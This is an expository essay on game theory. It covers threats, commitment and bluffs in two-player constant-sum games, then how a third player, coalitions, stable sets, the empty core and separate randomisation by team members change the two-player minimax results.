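Blue threatens to play row 1 unless Red agrees to play column 2 with probability 98 per cent and column 3 with probability 2 per cent. If Red refuses, Red's best reply to row 1 is column 1, and each side gets 1. If Red complies, Blue plays row 2 and expects about 9.8. Red expects about 2.1, almost all of it from the 2 per cent chance of getting 100, since Red otherwise gets only 1/10. Anderson uses "threat" more broadly than Schelling. In Anderson's sense, Blue has to prefer Red's compliance to carrying out the threat, but row 1 need not be a bad reply once Red has refused.

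Anderson also proves that, in games of this kind, a threat can never force the other side into a pure strategy. Suppose Blue demands that Red play a particular column. Blue will answer with whatever is best for Blue, which gives Red its worst result in that column. If Red refuses and Blue carries out its threat, Red can play the same column and do at least as well, so it loses nothing by refusing. A threat must therefore demand a mixed strategy, which Anderson thinks would be hard to enforce. A side can give up all but one of its options by dismantling weapons, but a mixed strategy requires it to keep an option it would rather use every time. In the example, Red would rather always play column 3 and get 100.

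The version of strict competition that looks only at pure strategies has some interest for the study of threats, because it includes games where the players disagree about every outcome and a threat can still work. Adler and colleagues, however, describe this version as "of no interest". Anderson suggests making the games zero-sum by changing the payoffs so that a tenfold advantage counts as 9 and a tenfold disadvantage as −9. The new payoffs describe a real conflict correctly only if they match the commanders' attitudes to risk.

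### Score and outcome

A LessWrong participant claimed that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player cannot hurt themselves in order to hurt the other player more. Another objected that people do this all the time in fights and computer games. A fighter may accept an injury to inflict a worse one, even though one fighter will win and the other will lose.

The two participants were measuring harm differently. Suppose Alice has a 40 per cent chance of winning a fight. She charges at Bob, loses three points of health, and takes five from him, which raises her chance of winning to 60 per cent. Both fighters have lost health, but if they care only about winning, Alice has gained exactly what Bob has lost. To hurt herself by that measure, she would have to reduce her own chance of winning, and that would raise Bob's by the same amount, so she can't give up five percentage points to take ten from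 him.

*Optimal guessing in 'Guess Who'* treats a children's guessing game as constant-sum. The winner gets a fixed payoff and the loser gets the opposite, so each player maximises the probability of winning. The number of suspects a player has eliminated matters only because it affects that probability.

If a contest can end only in a win or a loss, and the two players want opposite results, it is constant-sum however they feel about risk, because the payoff pairs for two outcomes always lie on a straight line. A draw adds a third outcome, which may not lie on that line. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines chess-like games as those with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, which puts a draw exactly halfway. If two chess players would both rather have a certain draw than an even chance of winning or losing,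 their payoffs no longer fit this definition, and they have a common interest in agreeing to a draw.

The LessWrong objection is right when players care about the score as well as the result. If Alice wants to win but also to avoid injury, losing health makes her worse off even if she wins. The fight then resembles the division of 100, and she can threaten Bob with a fight that would hurt them both.

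### Why Schelling thought most conflicts were mixed

Schelling thought that pure conflict between two opponents was a special case, which would occur in a war of complete extermination but not in other wars. Enemies usually have a common interest in limiting the damage, and each would rather get its way by threatening war than by fighting one. A labor strike can succeed without ruining the employer, and the most successful strike may never take place. Schelling called conflicts that include some common interest "mixed-motive" games. For him, winning means doing well by one's own values rather than doing better than one's opponent. A participant in the LessWrong discussion similarly argued that if the nuclear arms race had been zero-sum, war would have broken out long before, with weaker weapons.

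Two pure conflicts can combine into a mixed one when the same people face both at once. Suppose Alice and Bob inherit a piano and a car. The piano is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, while the car is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob. If they were arguing over only one of them, one person's gain would be the other's loss. But with both to divide, they can get 3 each if Alice has the piano and Bob has the car, or 1 each the other way round. Each may then have something the other wants more, and can threaten to keep it. Schelling notes that two pure conflicts leave room for this kind of negotiation unless the players trade off gains and losses at the same rate in both.

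He didn't count how many conflicts are mixed, and his examples come mostly from war, labour disputes and bargaining. But there is usually no reason for all the outcomes of a strike or a war to fall on one straight line, as they can under the rules of chess or matching pennies.

Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had been Britain's defence minister. Strachey knew that enemies could have some interests in common, but he told Schelling that until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*, he had not understood that the conflict and the common interests could be parts of a single structure.

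### Bluffs and mistakes

Suppose now that Bob doesn't know whether Alice would carry out her threat. In the division of 100, where each of them loses 10 if they fight, Alice demands 55 and says that she will fight if she doesn't get it. She may have committed herself, or she may be bluffing and ready to accept an even split. Let t be the probability Bob assigns to her being committed. He expects 40t + 50(1 − t) = 50 − 10t if he refuses and gets 45 if he agrees, so he will give in if t is greater than one half, even if Alice is bluffing. If she demands 59, he will give in only if t is greater than nine tenths.

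Alice has a reason to claim that she is committed whether or not it is true, so Bob can't just take her word. Fearon sees this as one of the main reasons rational leaders may go to war. Leaders have private information about their forces and their willingness to fight, and they can get a better deal by exaggerating. They may then fail to find an agreement that both sides would have preferred to war.

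Mistakes about who would win can also rule out an agreement. In Fearon's $100 example, if each side is certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war and will accept nothing less. In the version with a cost of 10, no division can satisfy both Alice and Bob if each believes they have more than a 60 per cent chance of winning, because each then expects more than 50 from fighting. Fearon argues that two fully rational leaders with the same information would agree about the odds, so when rational leaders disagree, at least one of them must know something the other doesn't.

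Mistakes can let a threat succeed even in a game that really is constant-sum. If fighting wastes nothing but Bob wrongly believes that he will lose 10 by fighting, Alice can still demand almost 60. Bob is much safer if he knows his own payoffs, because he can then work out his security level and play to guarantee it without knowing anything about what Alice wants. A bluff works against him only if it persuades him to take a risk, for example by making him think that Alice will be merciful.

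### Later opponents

A player may also carry out a threat that lowers its own payoff in order to influence people it will meet later. Suppose that after dealing with Bob, Alice will divide another 100 with each of several other people, on the same terms. Bob rejects her demand and offers an even split. If she fights him, she expects 40 instead of 50. But if the others hear about it and each then gives her almost 60 instead of 50, the gains from two of them are enough to cover her expected loss of 10. Her reputation commits her to the threat, just as a deposit that she would lose by backing down would. Schelling gives the example of governments that make a threat credible by treating it as a matter of national honour and prestige.

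This works only if the later opponents are unsure what kind of person Alice is or how many others she will meet. If everyone knows that she cares only about these payoffs and knows who will be last, her threats fail for the same reason that cooperation fails in a prisoners' dilemma played twice. She won't fight the last person, so she gains nothing by fighting the one before, and so on back to the first.

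Reputation can make a threat believable, but if Alice and Bob's own game is constant-sum, a punishment that lowers her payoff in that game still raises his. Later opponents change the relationship between Alice and Bob, because what she gains from her reputation comes from those opponents and not from him. She can therefore gain without Bob losing. They could even stage a fight to frighten her next opponent and share what she gets.

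## How a third player makes threats possible again

If the later opponents Alice wants to frighten also count as players, her threat can still work even when all the players' payoffs add up to a constant.

### Adding a bystander

Take any two-player game, with payoffs u₁ and u₂, and choose any number c. Now add a third player who has no decisions to make and whose payoff is

u₃ = c − u₁ − u₂.

The three payoffs add up to c in every outcome, so the new game is constant-sum. The original players have the same strategies and payoffs as before, so every threat that worked between them still works.

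Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this device in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where they called the extra participant a fictitious player. It allowed them to extend their theory from zero-sum games to all other games. As Demski notes in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, this works for any number of players, so any game with N players can be turned into a zero-sum game with N + 1.

Adding the bystander must leave the other players' payoffs unchanged. ProofWiki's *Non-Zero-Sum Game as Zero-Sum Game* gets this wrong by having the bystander collect any surplus from one of the other players. A payment between players doesn't change the total, and it alters the incentives of the player who pays.

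### The Row-Column game with a total of 3

If a bystander joins the Row-Column example and the three players' payoffs always add up to 3, the bystander gets 0 when Row plays i and 3 when Row plays ii. Payoffs are listed in the order Row, Column, bystander.

| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks i** | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| **Row picks ii** | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |

Column still moves first, and Row can still raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by committing to answer I with ii. If Column picked I and Row carried out the threat, Row would get 1 less and Column 2 less than if Row had played i, and the bystander would gain those 3 points. With only two players and a constant total, the point Row gave up would have gone to Column.

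The two-player proof relies on player 2's best move being the worst one for player 1. This need not hold with a third player, because Column's payoff is now 3 minus the combined payoff of Row and the bystander. Column therefore picks the move that minimizes their total, which can be good for Row. Under Row's threat, move I would give Row 0 and the bystander 3, while move II gives Row 2 and the bystander 0. Column picks II because it leaves Column with 1 instead of 0.

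Adding a third player does not make threats useful if the original two-player game was already constant-sum. The third player then gets the same payoff in every outcome, so the earlier proof still applies to the other two.

### Two equilibria with different payoffs

Row has four plans for answering Column's move:

| Row's answer to I | Row's answer to II | Payoffs if Column picks I | Payoffs if Column picks II |
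|---|---|---|---|
| i | i | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| i | ii | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 3 |
| ii | i | 0, 0, 3 | 2, 1, 0 |
| ii | ii | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |

Both equilibria of the original game carry over. In one, Row always answers with i, Column picks I, and the payoffs are (1, 2, 0). In the other, Row's threat to answer I with ii leads Column to pick II, and the payoffs are (2, 1, 0).

Row's plan isn't credible, which is a possible reason to reject the equilibrium with the threat. But in a two-player constant-sum game, even a plan that isn't credible could not change what anyone gets in equilibrium. Some threats in three-player constant-sum games also need no commitment. Myerson's two-round example becomes constant-sum if a bystander receives whatever is left of 100 in each round. In the first round, the bystander gets 40 if both players are friendly, 60 if both are aggressive, and 50 if only one is.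 In the second, it gets 0 if both are friendly and 60 otherwise.

The two players' payoffs are the same as before, so the threat to be aggressive in the second round is still credible and still keeps both of them friendly in the first. If they carry it out, each of them loses 30 and the bystander gains 60.

### What happens to the minimax guarantees

The earlier proof that each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game relied on inferring "Row can't lose if Column switches" from "Column can't gain by switching". This inference fails when a third player is present as a bystander, because Column's switch can then help both Row and Column or hurt them both.

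The players also can no longer freely combine strategies from different equilibria. In a two-player constant-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player is a best reply to any equilibrium strategy of the other, so they don't need to agree on which equilibrium they are playing. Here, if Row makes its threat and Column picks I, expecting Row to give in, each is following a strategy that belongs to some equilibrium, but the result is (0, 0, 3), which is worse for both of them than either equilibrium.

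An equilibrium strategy also no longer guarantees its equilibrium payoff. Row's threatening plan gives Row 2 in equilibrium but guarantees nothing. Row can guarantee itself 1 by always answering with i, while Column and the bystander can each guarantee only 0. These three security levels add up to 1, which leaves 2 of the 3 points for the players to fight or bargain over. In a two-player constant-sum game, the security levels add up to the whole total.

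A guarantee can fail even in a symmetric game where everyone moves at once. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) describes one called Matching. Three players each choose one of two actions, such as calling "heads" or "tails". If all three choices agree, each player gets ⅓. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get ½ each. In one equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin and expects ⅓.

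But two of the players could agree to make the same call and toss a single coin to decide which. The third player then matches them half the time, so it expects only 1/6 whatever it does. It can guarantee itself this much by tossing its own coin, and no strategy guarantees more. If the other two had to toss separate coins, even weighted ones, they could not hold the third player below 1/3. The most a player can guarantee itself equals the least the others can hold it to only if the others can coordinate their random choices and so act as a single opponent.

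Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker*, study how a coalition's results depend on whether its members can communicate fully or only partly. They find three values for symmetric games in which everyone else combines against player 1, whereas the two-player theory has one. The symmetric equilibrium gives only one of the three, so a player who knows that equilibrium still doesn't know what to expect from a coalition.

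### Computing an equilibrium

*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that a computer can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. No polynomial-time method is known for two-player games in general. Finding an equilibrium in them is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method.

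This difficulty carries over to constant-sum games with three players. Someone with a fast way to find equilibria in those games could take any two-player game, add a bystander, find an equilibrium of the larger game and ignore the bystander. The other two players' strategies would be an equilibrium of the original game. Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016) draw this conclusion in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* and remark that von Neumann's theorem therefore seems to apply very narrowly.

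Working out how low two players can force a third player's payoff can also be hard. Borgs and colleagues proved that comparing this payoff with a given number is NP-hard in a three-player game, according to an abstract in the publication list *Papers by topic, in reverse chronological order*. The problem is hard when the two opponents randomise separately. If they can toss a shared coin, as in the example from Matching, they can be treated as one player and the problem becomes easy again.

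### When the third player can act

A third player who makes no decisions and gains whatever the others lose is enough to show that a constant total doesn't rule out threats that would hurt the player who carries them out. Such a player may look like a mathematical trick, but some real people are in a similar position, such as the colleagues of the two feuding managers in the LessWrong discussion.

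However, a bystander who stands to gain 3 may get involved. Suppose the payoffs are amounts of money, everyone cares only about the average amount they receive, and the bystander can pay Row. If Column picks I, Row gets 1 by playing i, so the bystander can offer Row 1.5 to play ii instead. If Row accepts, the payoffs after the payment are (1.5, 0, 1.5). If Column picks II, the bystander has to offer more than 2, which it can still afford. The bribe makes the punishment Row's best choice, so Row's threat becomes a warning, and Row no longer needs a deposit to make it believable.

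Row and the bystander want different things from this arrangement. If the bystander publicly promises to pay Row only for answering I with ii, Column will pick II. Row then gets 2, but the bystander gets nothing because Row never has to do the damage. The bystander does better by waiting until Column has moved, or by offering to pay for ii whichever Column picks.

After picking I, Column can also offer Row part of Column's 2 points for playing i. Row now has two players bidding for its cooperation, and its final payoff depends on what each possible coalition can secure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called such payments "compensations". The Mathematical Association of America reproduces their book's table of contents, which includes the heading "Necessity of compensations between three or more players".

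The third player can also be someone with a choice but no stake in it. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) gives the example of a car driver and a motorcyclist who have both run out of petrol at a remote filling station. The attendant has five litres left, just enough to get one of them to the next town, and doesn't care who buys it. If he is sure to sell to one of them, exactly one driver succeeds, so the payoffs have a constant sum. Neither driver can be sure of succeeding without the attendant's help. The attendant could demand a high price from the car driver by threatening to sell to the motorcyclist, and carrying out the threat would leave him no worse off.

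If both players in a two-player game form a coalition, they have nobody left to play against, but Butte points out that two players in a three-player game can combine and still play against the third.

### Games made of separate contests

Some games with many players keep part of the two-player theory. Cai and Daskalakis (*On minmax theorems for multiplayer games*, 2011) and later Cai and colleagues studied games made up of contests between pairs of players. Each player chooses one strategy, uses it in all of its contests, and gets the sum of the results. If everyone's payoffs always add up to zero, the game is called a zero-sum polymatrix game.

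One of Cai and colleagues' examples has several evaders and inspectors. Each evader chooses an exit, and each inspector watches one exit in their own area. An evader wins a point if their exit is unwatched; otherwise, the inspector watching it wins the point. The total therefore always equals the number of evaders. The separate contests are not constant-sum as described here, but Cai and colleagues prove that the payoffs can always be rearranged to make each contest constant-sum without changing any player's overall payoff.

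Equilibria in these games are easy to compute. For any combination of mixed strategies, consider the sum of the payoffs that each player could get by switching to its best reply while the others stayed put. This sum can't be below zero, because a best reply gives each player at least its present payoff, and the present payoffs add up to zero. The sum equals zero only if nobody can gain by switching, so we can find an equilibrium by minimizing it.

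That is true of any zero-sum game. But in a game made of pairwise contests, a player's payoff from each strategy is a sum of amounts, one for each opponent, and each amount depends only on that opponent's choice. Minimising the sum is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

Two other properties still hold. If every player averages its strategies from two equilibria, the result is another equilibrium. And if each player in repeated play uses a learning method that does as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy would have done, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) gives an approximate version of this result. If no player could gain more than ε on average by switching to a fixed strategy, the n players' average strategies form an equilibrium to within nε.

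These results require every pair of players to be opponents. Cai and Daskalakis show that finding an equilibrium becomes PPAD-complete again if some pairs play zero-sum games and others play games in which both players get the same payoff.

Even when all the contests are zero-sum, the players no longer have a unique value. Cai and colleagues give an example with three players, a, b and c. Player a always calls "heads", while b and c each choose between "heads" and "tails". Player a wins a point from b if their calls match and loses one to b if they differ. Player b plays c by the same rule, with b winning the point if their calls match.

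If c calls "heads", b gets 0 whatever it calls, because it wins one contest and loses the other. In one equilibrium, b calls "tails" and the payoffs to a, b and c are (−1, 0, 1). In another, b tosses a fair coin and every player's expected payoff is 0. Player c could guarantee itself 0 by tossing a coin too, but it doesn't do so in any equilibrium. If it did, b would call "tails" to beat a, and c would then prefer to call "heads" every time.

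Combining strategies from different equilibria doesn't always produce an equilibrium either. In another of their games, each of three players wants to match one of the others and differ from the third. Everyone calling "heads" is an equilibrium, and so is everyone calling "tails". But if player a calls "tails" while the other two call "heads", player c gets −2 and could get 2 by switching to "tails".

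Coalitions still matter in these games. In the example with a, b and c, players b and c can each guarantee only 0 alone, but together they can guarantee a total of 1, because b can call "tails", which takes a point from a. Player c therefore has a reason to pay b to do this, and a has a reason to pay b to toss a coin instead. Since b gets 0 either way before any payment, it can threaten each of them with the other's preferred choice without losing anything.

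Threats that would hurt the player who carries them out can return as well. If Row and Column choose at the same time, the Row-Column game with a bystander is made of two pairwise contests. In one, Row and Column divide 3 points. Column gets 2 at i,I and 1 at i,II, and Row gets the rest. If Row plays ii, it gets all 3. In the other contest, Row gives the bystander 3 points if it plays ii. Adding the two contests together gives the payoffs in the original table. Row always prefers i, so Column picks I, and this is the only equilibrium.

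When Row can see Column's move before answering it, the game no longer has this pairwise form. If Row always answers with i, the bystander gets 0 whatever Column does. If Row uses its threatening plan, the bystander gets 3 when Column picks I and 0 when Column picks II. The effect of Column's move on the bystander depends on Row's plan, so the bystander's payoff can't be split into one part from Row and another from Column. Giving players opportunities to commit can therefore remove a game's pairwise form, although a two-player constant-sum game remains constant-sum.

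A stronger restriction can make both threats and coalitions useless. In *Stochastic Multi-Player Competitive Games in Discrete Time*, Guo and Rutkowski (2014) study a model based on contracts in which several parties compete for a fixed total. Each party either takes a predetermined amount or waits, and a formula spreads the resulting gains and losses among those who wait. In some of these games, which allow only pure strategies, each player has a unique value. These games satisfy a condition from earlier work by Kats and Thisse that when a player gains by changing its own strategy, nobody else gains from the change. A player therefore can't hurt anyone else by switching to a strategy that hurts itself, which rules out threats to do so. Guo and Rutkowski also identify a subclass in which a coalition's value is the sum of its members' separate values, so the members gain nothing by combining.

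## What a coalition can secure, and why no division is stable

### Treating a coalition as one player

Aumann points out in *Lectures on Game Theory* that more than two players cannot have completely opposed interests. If Bob and Carol both disagree with Alice about which of two outcomes is better, they agree with each other. But when the payoffs add up to a constant, a group of players does have interests opposed to those of everyone outside it, because whatever the group gains in total, the others lose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could therefore apply the minimax theorem to games with any number of players.

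Suppose the payoffs always add up to c. A coalition S is a set of players who choose their strategies together against the rest. It can pick any combination of its members' strategies, and it can also pick among these combinations at random. Write E(P, Q) for the expected total payoff to the members of S when S uses the mixture P and the other players, also acting together, use the mixture Q. The others then expect c − E(P, Q). This is a two-player constant-sum game, so

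v(S) = max over P of [ min over Q of E(P, Q) ] = min over Q of [ max over P of E(P, Q) ].

The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff it can guarantee its members when everyone else acts against it. The others can hold S to v(S), so since all payoffs add up to c, they can guarantee themselves c − v(S). They can't guarantee more, because S can always get v(S). The worth of a coalition and the worth of everyone outside it therefore add up to c. The worth of a single player is its security level.

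If two coalitions with no members in common merge, they can secure at least the sum of their separate worths, because each can keep playing the strategy that guaranteed its own worth.

For the rest of this section, payoffs are amounts of money, so they can be added up. Each player cares about the average amount they receive, and players can sign binding agreements and pay each other. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, calls payments between players "side payments".

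In the Row-Column game with a bystander and a total of 3, the worths are as follows.

| One player | Worth | The other two | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 1 | Column and the bystander | 2 |
| Column | 0 | Row and the bystander | 3 |
| Bystander | 0 | Row and Column | 3 |

Each player's worth alone is the security level found earlier. Row and the bystander can take all 3 points if Row plays ii, and Row and Column can do so if Row plays i. Any two players can secure 2 points more together than separately.

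### Offers and counter-offers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's main example with three players is a majority game, in which any two players can take the whole prize of 1. Alice, Bob and Carol each name one of the other two. If two of them name each other, those two split the prize. Otherwise, each gets ⅓. A single player is worth 0, because the other two can name each other. A pair is worth 1, and so are all three players together.

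The example is more general than it looks. In any three-player constant-sum game, Alice and Bob together are worth c − v(Carol). By joining forces they therefore gain

c − v(Alice) − v(Bob) − v(Carol).

With three players, every pair gains the same amount by joining forces. If that amount is zero, players have no reason to form a coalition. If it is positive, the game is a majority game over a prize of that size, with each player's security level added as a fixed payment. The Row-Column game with a bystander is a majority game over a prize of 2, plus 1 point for Row. With four or more players, some coalitions can gain more than others, which makes some players stronger.

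Suppose Alice and Bob agree to take 0.5 each and leave Carol with nothing. Carol can offer Alice 0.6 to change partners. The bargaining might then continue as follows.

| Proposal | Alice | Bob | Carol | Who prefers it to the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob split the prize | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Carol makes Alice an offer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | Alice and Carol |
| Bob makes Carol an offer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Bob and Carol |
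| Alice makes Bob an offer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | Alice and Bob |
| Carol makes Alice an offer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Alice and Carol |

Two players support each proposal and can carry it out whatever the third does. No division ends the bargaining, because some player always gets a positive amount, which the other two can take and share.

Alice can also use Carol's offer without accepting it, by telling Bob that she will leave unless he gives her 0.6. Leaving would hurt Bob, but in Schelling's terms this is a warning rather than a threat, because Alice would do better by leaving. She doesn't need a deposit or a reputation to make Bob believe her, only proof that Carol made the offer. She couldn't do this in a two-player game, because there would be no other player to join.

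Bob has the same alternative, which limits what Alice can demand. If she insists on 0.6, he can offer Carol an even split. To outbid him, Alice would have to give Carol more than ½, leaving herself less than ½. If any player asks for more than half the prize, the other two can both do better by combining and taking half each.

In any three-player constant-sum game, the same reasoning gives the amount each player can demand from a partnership. Any two players' amounts must add up to what that pair can secure. In the majority game, each player can demand ½. In the Row-Column game with a bystander, Row can demand 2, and Column and the bystander can each demand 1. Row also got 2 from Column by threatening to play ii, but here Row doesn't have to commit to anything. Column agrees to take 1 because Row could get 2 from the bystander instead.

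### Stable sets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not try to pick out one correct division of the prize. They looked for a set of divisions that could serve together as an accepted standard of behaviour. One division dominates another if some coalition prefers it, every member included, and can secure what it gives them. A stable set has two properties:

- No division in the set dominates another division in the set.
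- Every division outside the set is dominated by some division in it.

In the majority game, the three even splits between two players form a stable set:

(½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½).

Moving from one of these to another makes only one player better off, and a single player can't secure anything, so none of them dominates another. In any division outside the set, at least two players get less than ½, because if two players got ½ or more, they would have exactly ½ each and the division would be one of the three. The two players who get less than ½ both prefer the division that gives them ½ each, so that division dominates the one outside the set.

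If Alice accepts Carol's offer of 0.6, the division becomes (0.6, 0, 0.4). This dominates the even split between Alice and Bob, but it lies outside the set, and (0, ½, ½) dominates it. If Alice leaves Bob for an extra 0.1, Bob can offer Carol ½ instead of 0.4, and Alice may end up with nothing.

The definition requires only that such a reply exists. Alice could reply to Bob in turn, but the definition doesn't cover later replies. The economist Chander has proposed an "infinitely farsighted" version to address criticisms of the traditional definition. He proves that sets meeting his definition exist in every three-player game where coalitions never lose by merging, which includes the majority game.

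The majority game also has stable sets that treat one player differently from the others. One such set consists of every division that gives Carol 0.2 and splits the remaining 0.8 between Alice and Bob. Moving from one of these divisions to another leaves Carol's share unchanged, and whatever Alice gains Bob loses, so no two players can both prefer the move.

For any division outside the set, two players would both do better under a division inside it. If Carol gets more than 0.2, say 0.3, then Alice and Bob have only 0.7 between them, and both can gain by cutting Carol back to 0.2. If Carol gets less than 0.2, she and one of the other players can both gain. For example, if Alice has 0.3, Bob has 0.6 and Carol has 0.1, then Alice and Carol both prefer the division that gives Alice 0.8 and Carol 0.2.

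Sets like this are called discriminatory. Carol's fixed share can be any amount from 0 up to, but not including, ½. The argument fails at ½ because if Alice and Bob have ½ each, neither would gain by joining Carol and giving her ½. Any of the three players can have the fixed share, and its size can vary within this range, so there are infinitely many stable sets.

When Carol's share is 0, she can still make offers. If Alice has 0.3 and Bob has 0.7, Carol can offer Alice 0.6, which would leave Bob with 0. Bob can then win Alice back by offering her 0.65 and keeping 0.35. Carol's offer has helped raise Alice's share from 0.3 to 0.65, but Carol still has 0.

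The theory predicts very little, because every possible division of the prize is in some stable set. In any division, at least one player gets ⅓ or less, so the division belongs to the discriminatory set that fixes that player's share at that amount. The theory only specifies which divisions can go together in one standard of behaviour. It doesn't explain how the players came to have that standard or, in a discriminatory set, how the two favoured players divide what remains.

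In larger games there may be no stable set. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* notes that there are general existence theorems for equilibria but none for stable sets. Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, concludes from a counterexample by the mathematician William Lucas that we can't in general use stable sets to predict what will happen in a game. Nisan suggests a broader definition that lets players hold different beliefs and under which every game has a solution.

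### Why the core is empty

A stricter requirement is that no coalition can do better by acting alone. The core is the set of divisions that meet this requirement. A division is in the core if its shares add up to c and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, where x(S) is the total that the division gives to the members of S.

Suppose a constant-sum game has a division in its core. Take any coalition S. Its members must get at least v(S), and the remaining players must get at least their own worth, which is c − v(S). But the remaining players get c − x(S). So

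c − x(S) ≥ c − v(S), which means that x(S) ≤ v(S).

Together with x(S) ≥ v(S), this gives x(S) = v(S), so every coalition must receive exactly its worth. This includes coalitions of one, so each player must receive exactly its security level. The worth of every coalition is therefore the sum of its members' security levels.

The core is therefore empty in every constant-sum game where players gain anything by joining forces, which means no division can satisfy every coalition.

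In a two-player game, the condition always holds, because the two security levels add up to c. The core contains only one division, which gives each player its minimax payoff. The same is true of the games in which Guo and Rutkowski found that a coalition's value is the sum of its members' individual values.

In the majority game, no division satisfies every pair. Each pair can secure 1, so it must get at least 1. Adding up this requirement for the three pairs counts every player twice, so the three shares must total at least 1.5, but only 1 is available. If all three players could produce 1.5 by working together, while each pair could still secure only 1, giving everyone ½ would satisfy every coalition. In a constant-sum game, though, bringing in the last player can't add anything to the total.

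Bargaining can end even when the core is empty, because a contract, a penalty or a custom can keep a division in place when the payoffs alone can't. If Alice and Bob sign a binding contract before Carol can make an offer, they keep ½ each. Under an equal division of the prize among all three, each pair has ⅔ and could secure 1, so a penalty of ⅓ for any pair that breaks away would be enough to protect the division.

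### Partners who randomise separately

So far, a coalition has acted as if it were one player. In the Matching game, this required the partners to coordinate their random choices, which separate people may not be able to do.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each call "heads" or "tails". Alice and Bob win a prize of 1 between them if they make the same call and Carol makes the other. Otherwise Carol wins the prize.

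If Alice and Bob base their calls on one coin that only they can see, Carol matches them half the time whatever she does, so they win with probability ½. Carol can prevent them from doing better by tossing a coin of her own, so the value of their coalition is ½.

Now suppose they have to randomise separately. Alice calls "heads" with probability p, and Bob does so with probability q. If Carol calls "tails", they win with probability pq. If she calls "heads", they win with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The smaller of these two numbers can't be larger than the square root of their product, which is

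√[ p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) ].

Since p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are never more than ¼, the square root of their product is never more than ¼. Alice and Bob can therefore guarantee themselves at most ¼, which they do by each tossing a fair coin. Half the time their coins disagree, and then they lose no matter what Carol does.

Carol can't guarantee herself ¾, however. Suppose she calls "heads" with probability r. If Alice and Bob both happen to call "tails", they win with probability r, and if both call "heads", they win with probability 1 − r. One of these is at least ½, so Carol can't guarantee more than ½. Alice and Bob need a shared coin only to make matching calls that Carol can't predict.

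Alice and Bob can guarantee themselves ¼ of the prize and Carol can guarantee herself ½, so neither side can guarantee itself the remaining quarter. The minimax equality has failed, and the order of commitment matters again. Alice and Bob can win half the time if Carol has to announce her probabilities first, but they win only a quarter of the time if they have to announce theirs first.

Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, measure how large this failure can be. They consider two teams of k players who each have two choices, with payoffs between −1 and 1. A team can gain at most 2(1 − 2^(1−k)) by committing last rather than first, and some games reach this limit. The limit is 0 for single players, 1 for teams of two and 1.5 for teams of three. It approaches 2, the whole range of possible payoffs, as the teams grow. They studied such teams partly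 because some models of evolution treat a species as a team of genes that vary independently.

They also prove that if k members have m choices each, the members can randomise separately so that every combination keeps at least 1/m^(k−1) of its probability in the joint plan. A coalition whose payoff can't fall below zero can therefore secure at least that fraction of its worth. For Alice and Bob the fraction is one half, and the ¼ they can secure by randomising separately is exactly half their worth of ½.

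The members can't do this just by copying their own parts of the joint plan. Suppose the plan has both call "heads" once in a hundred games and "tails" otherwise. If each independently calls "heads" once in a hundred games, they both call it in the same game only once in ten thousand. Raising each member's rate to about seven in a hundred increases this to about once in two hundred games, still half as often as the plan requires.

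Work on this problem goes back to *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997). According to Schulman and Vazirani, it studied a team facing a single opponent and proved that the team's best separate strategies always form part of a Nash equilibrium. In the example, everyone tossing a fair coin is such an equilibrium. No equilibrium gives Alice and Bob more than ¼, since Carol could always hold them to that, but some give them less. If all three call "heads", Alice and Bob get nothing, and neither can change this alone, because if one switched, their calls would no longer match. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) suggests applying the idea to security, where one defender may control several resources that can't communicate.

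### What coordination is worth in small games

Buck and colleagues calculate the effect of coordination in several symmetric zero-sum games. The table shows Carol's expected payoffs. In the symmetric equilibrium column, everyone plays independently, and in the other two columns, Alice and Bob combine against her.

| Game | Alice and Bob share a random signal | Alice and Bob randomise separately | Symmetric equilibrium |
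|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices, odd player loses | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two choices, odd player wins | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Three choices, odd player loses | −4/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three choices, odd player wins | −2/3 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Guts poker, one round | about −0.0056 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four games, the players choose at the same time. If exactly two players match, the odd player either pays 1 to each of the others or receives 1 from each, depending on the game. If all three choices are the same or all are different, nobody pays. The version with two choices and a losing odd player is the Matching game described earlier, with payoffs on a different scale. Alice and Bob need a shared signal in that game because without one they sometimes fail to match, and one of them becomes the odd player.

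When the odd player wins and there are only two options, Alice and Bob don't need to randomise. One always picks the first option and the other always picks the second. Carol has to match one of them, so she loses 1 every time, even if she knows their plan.

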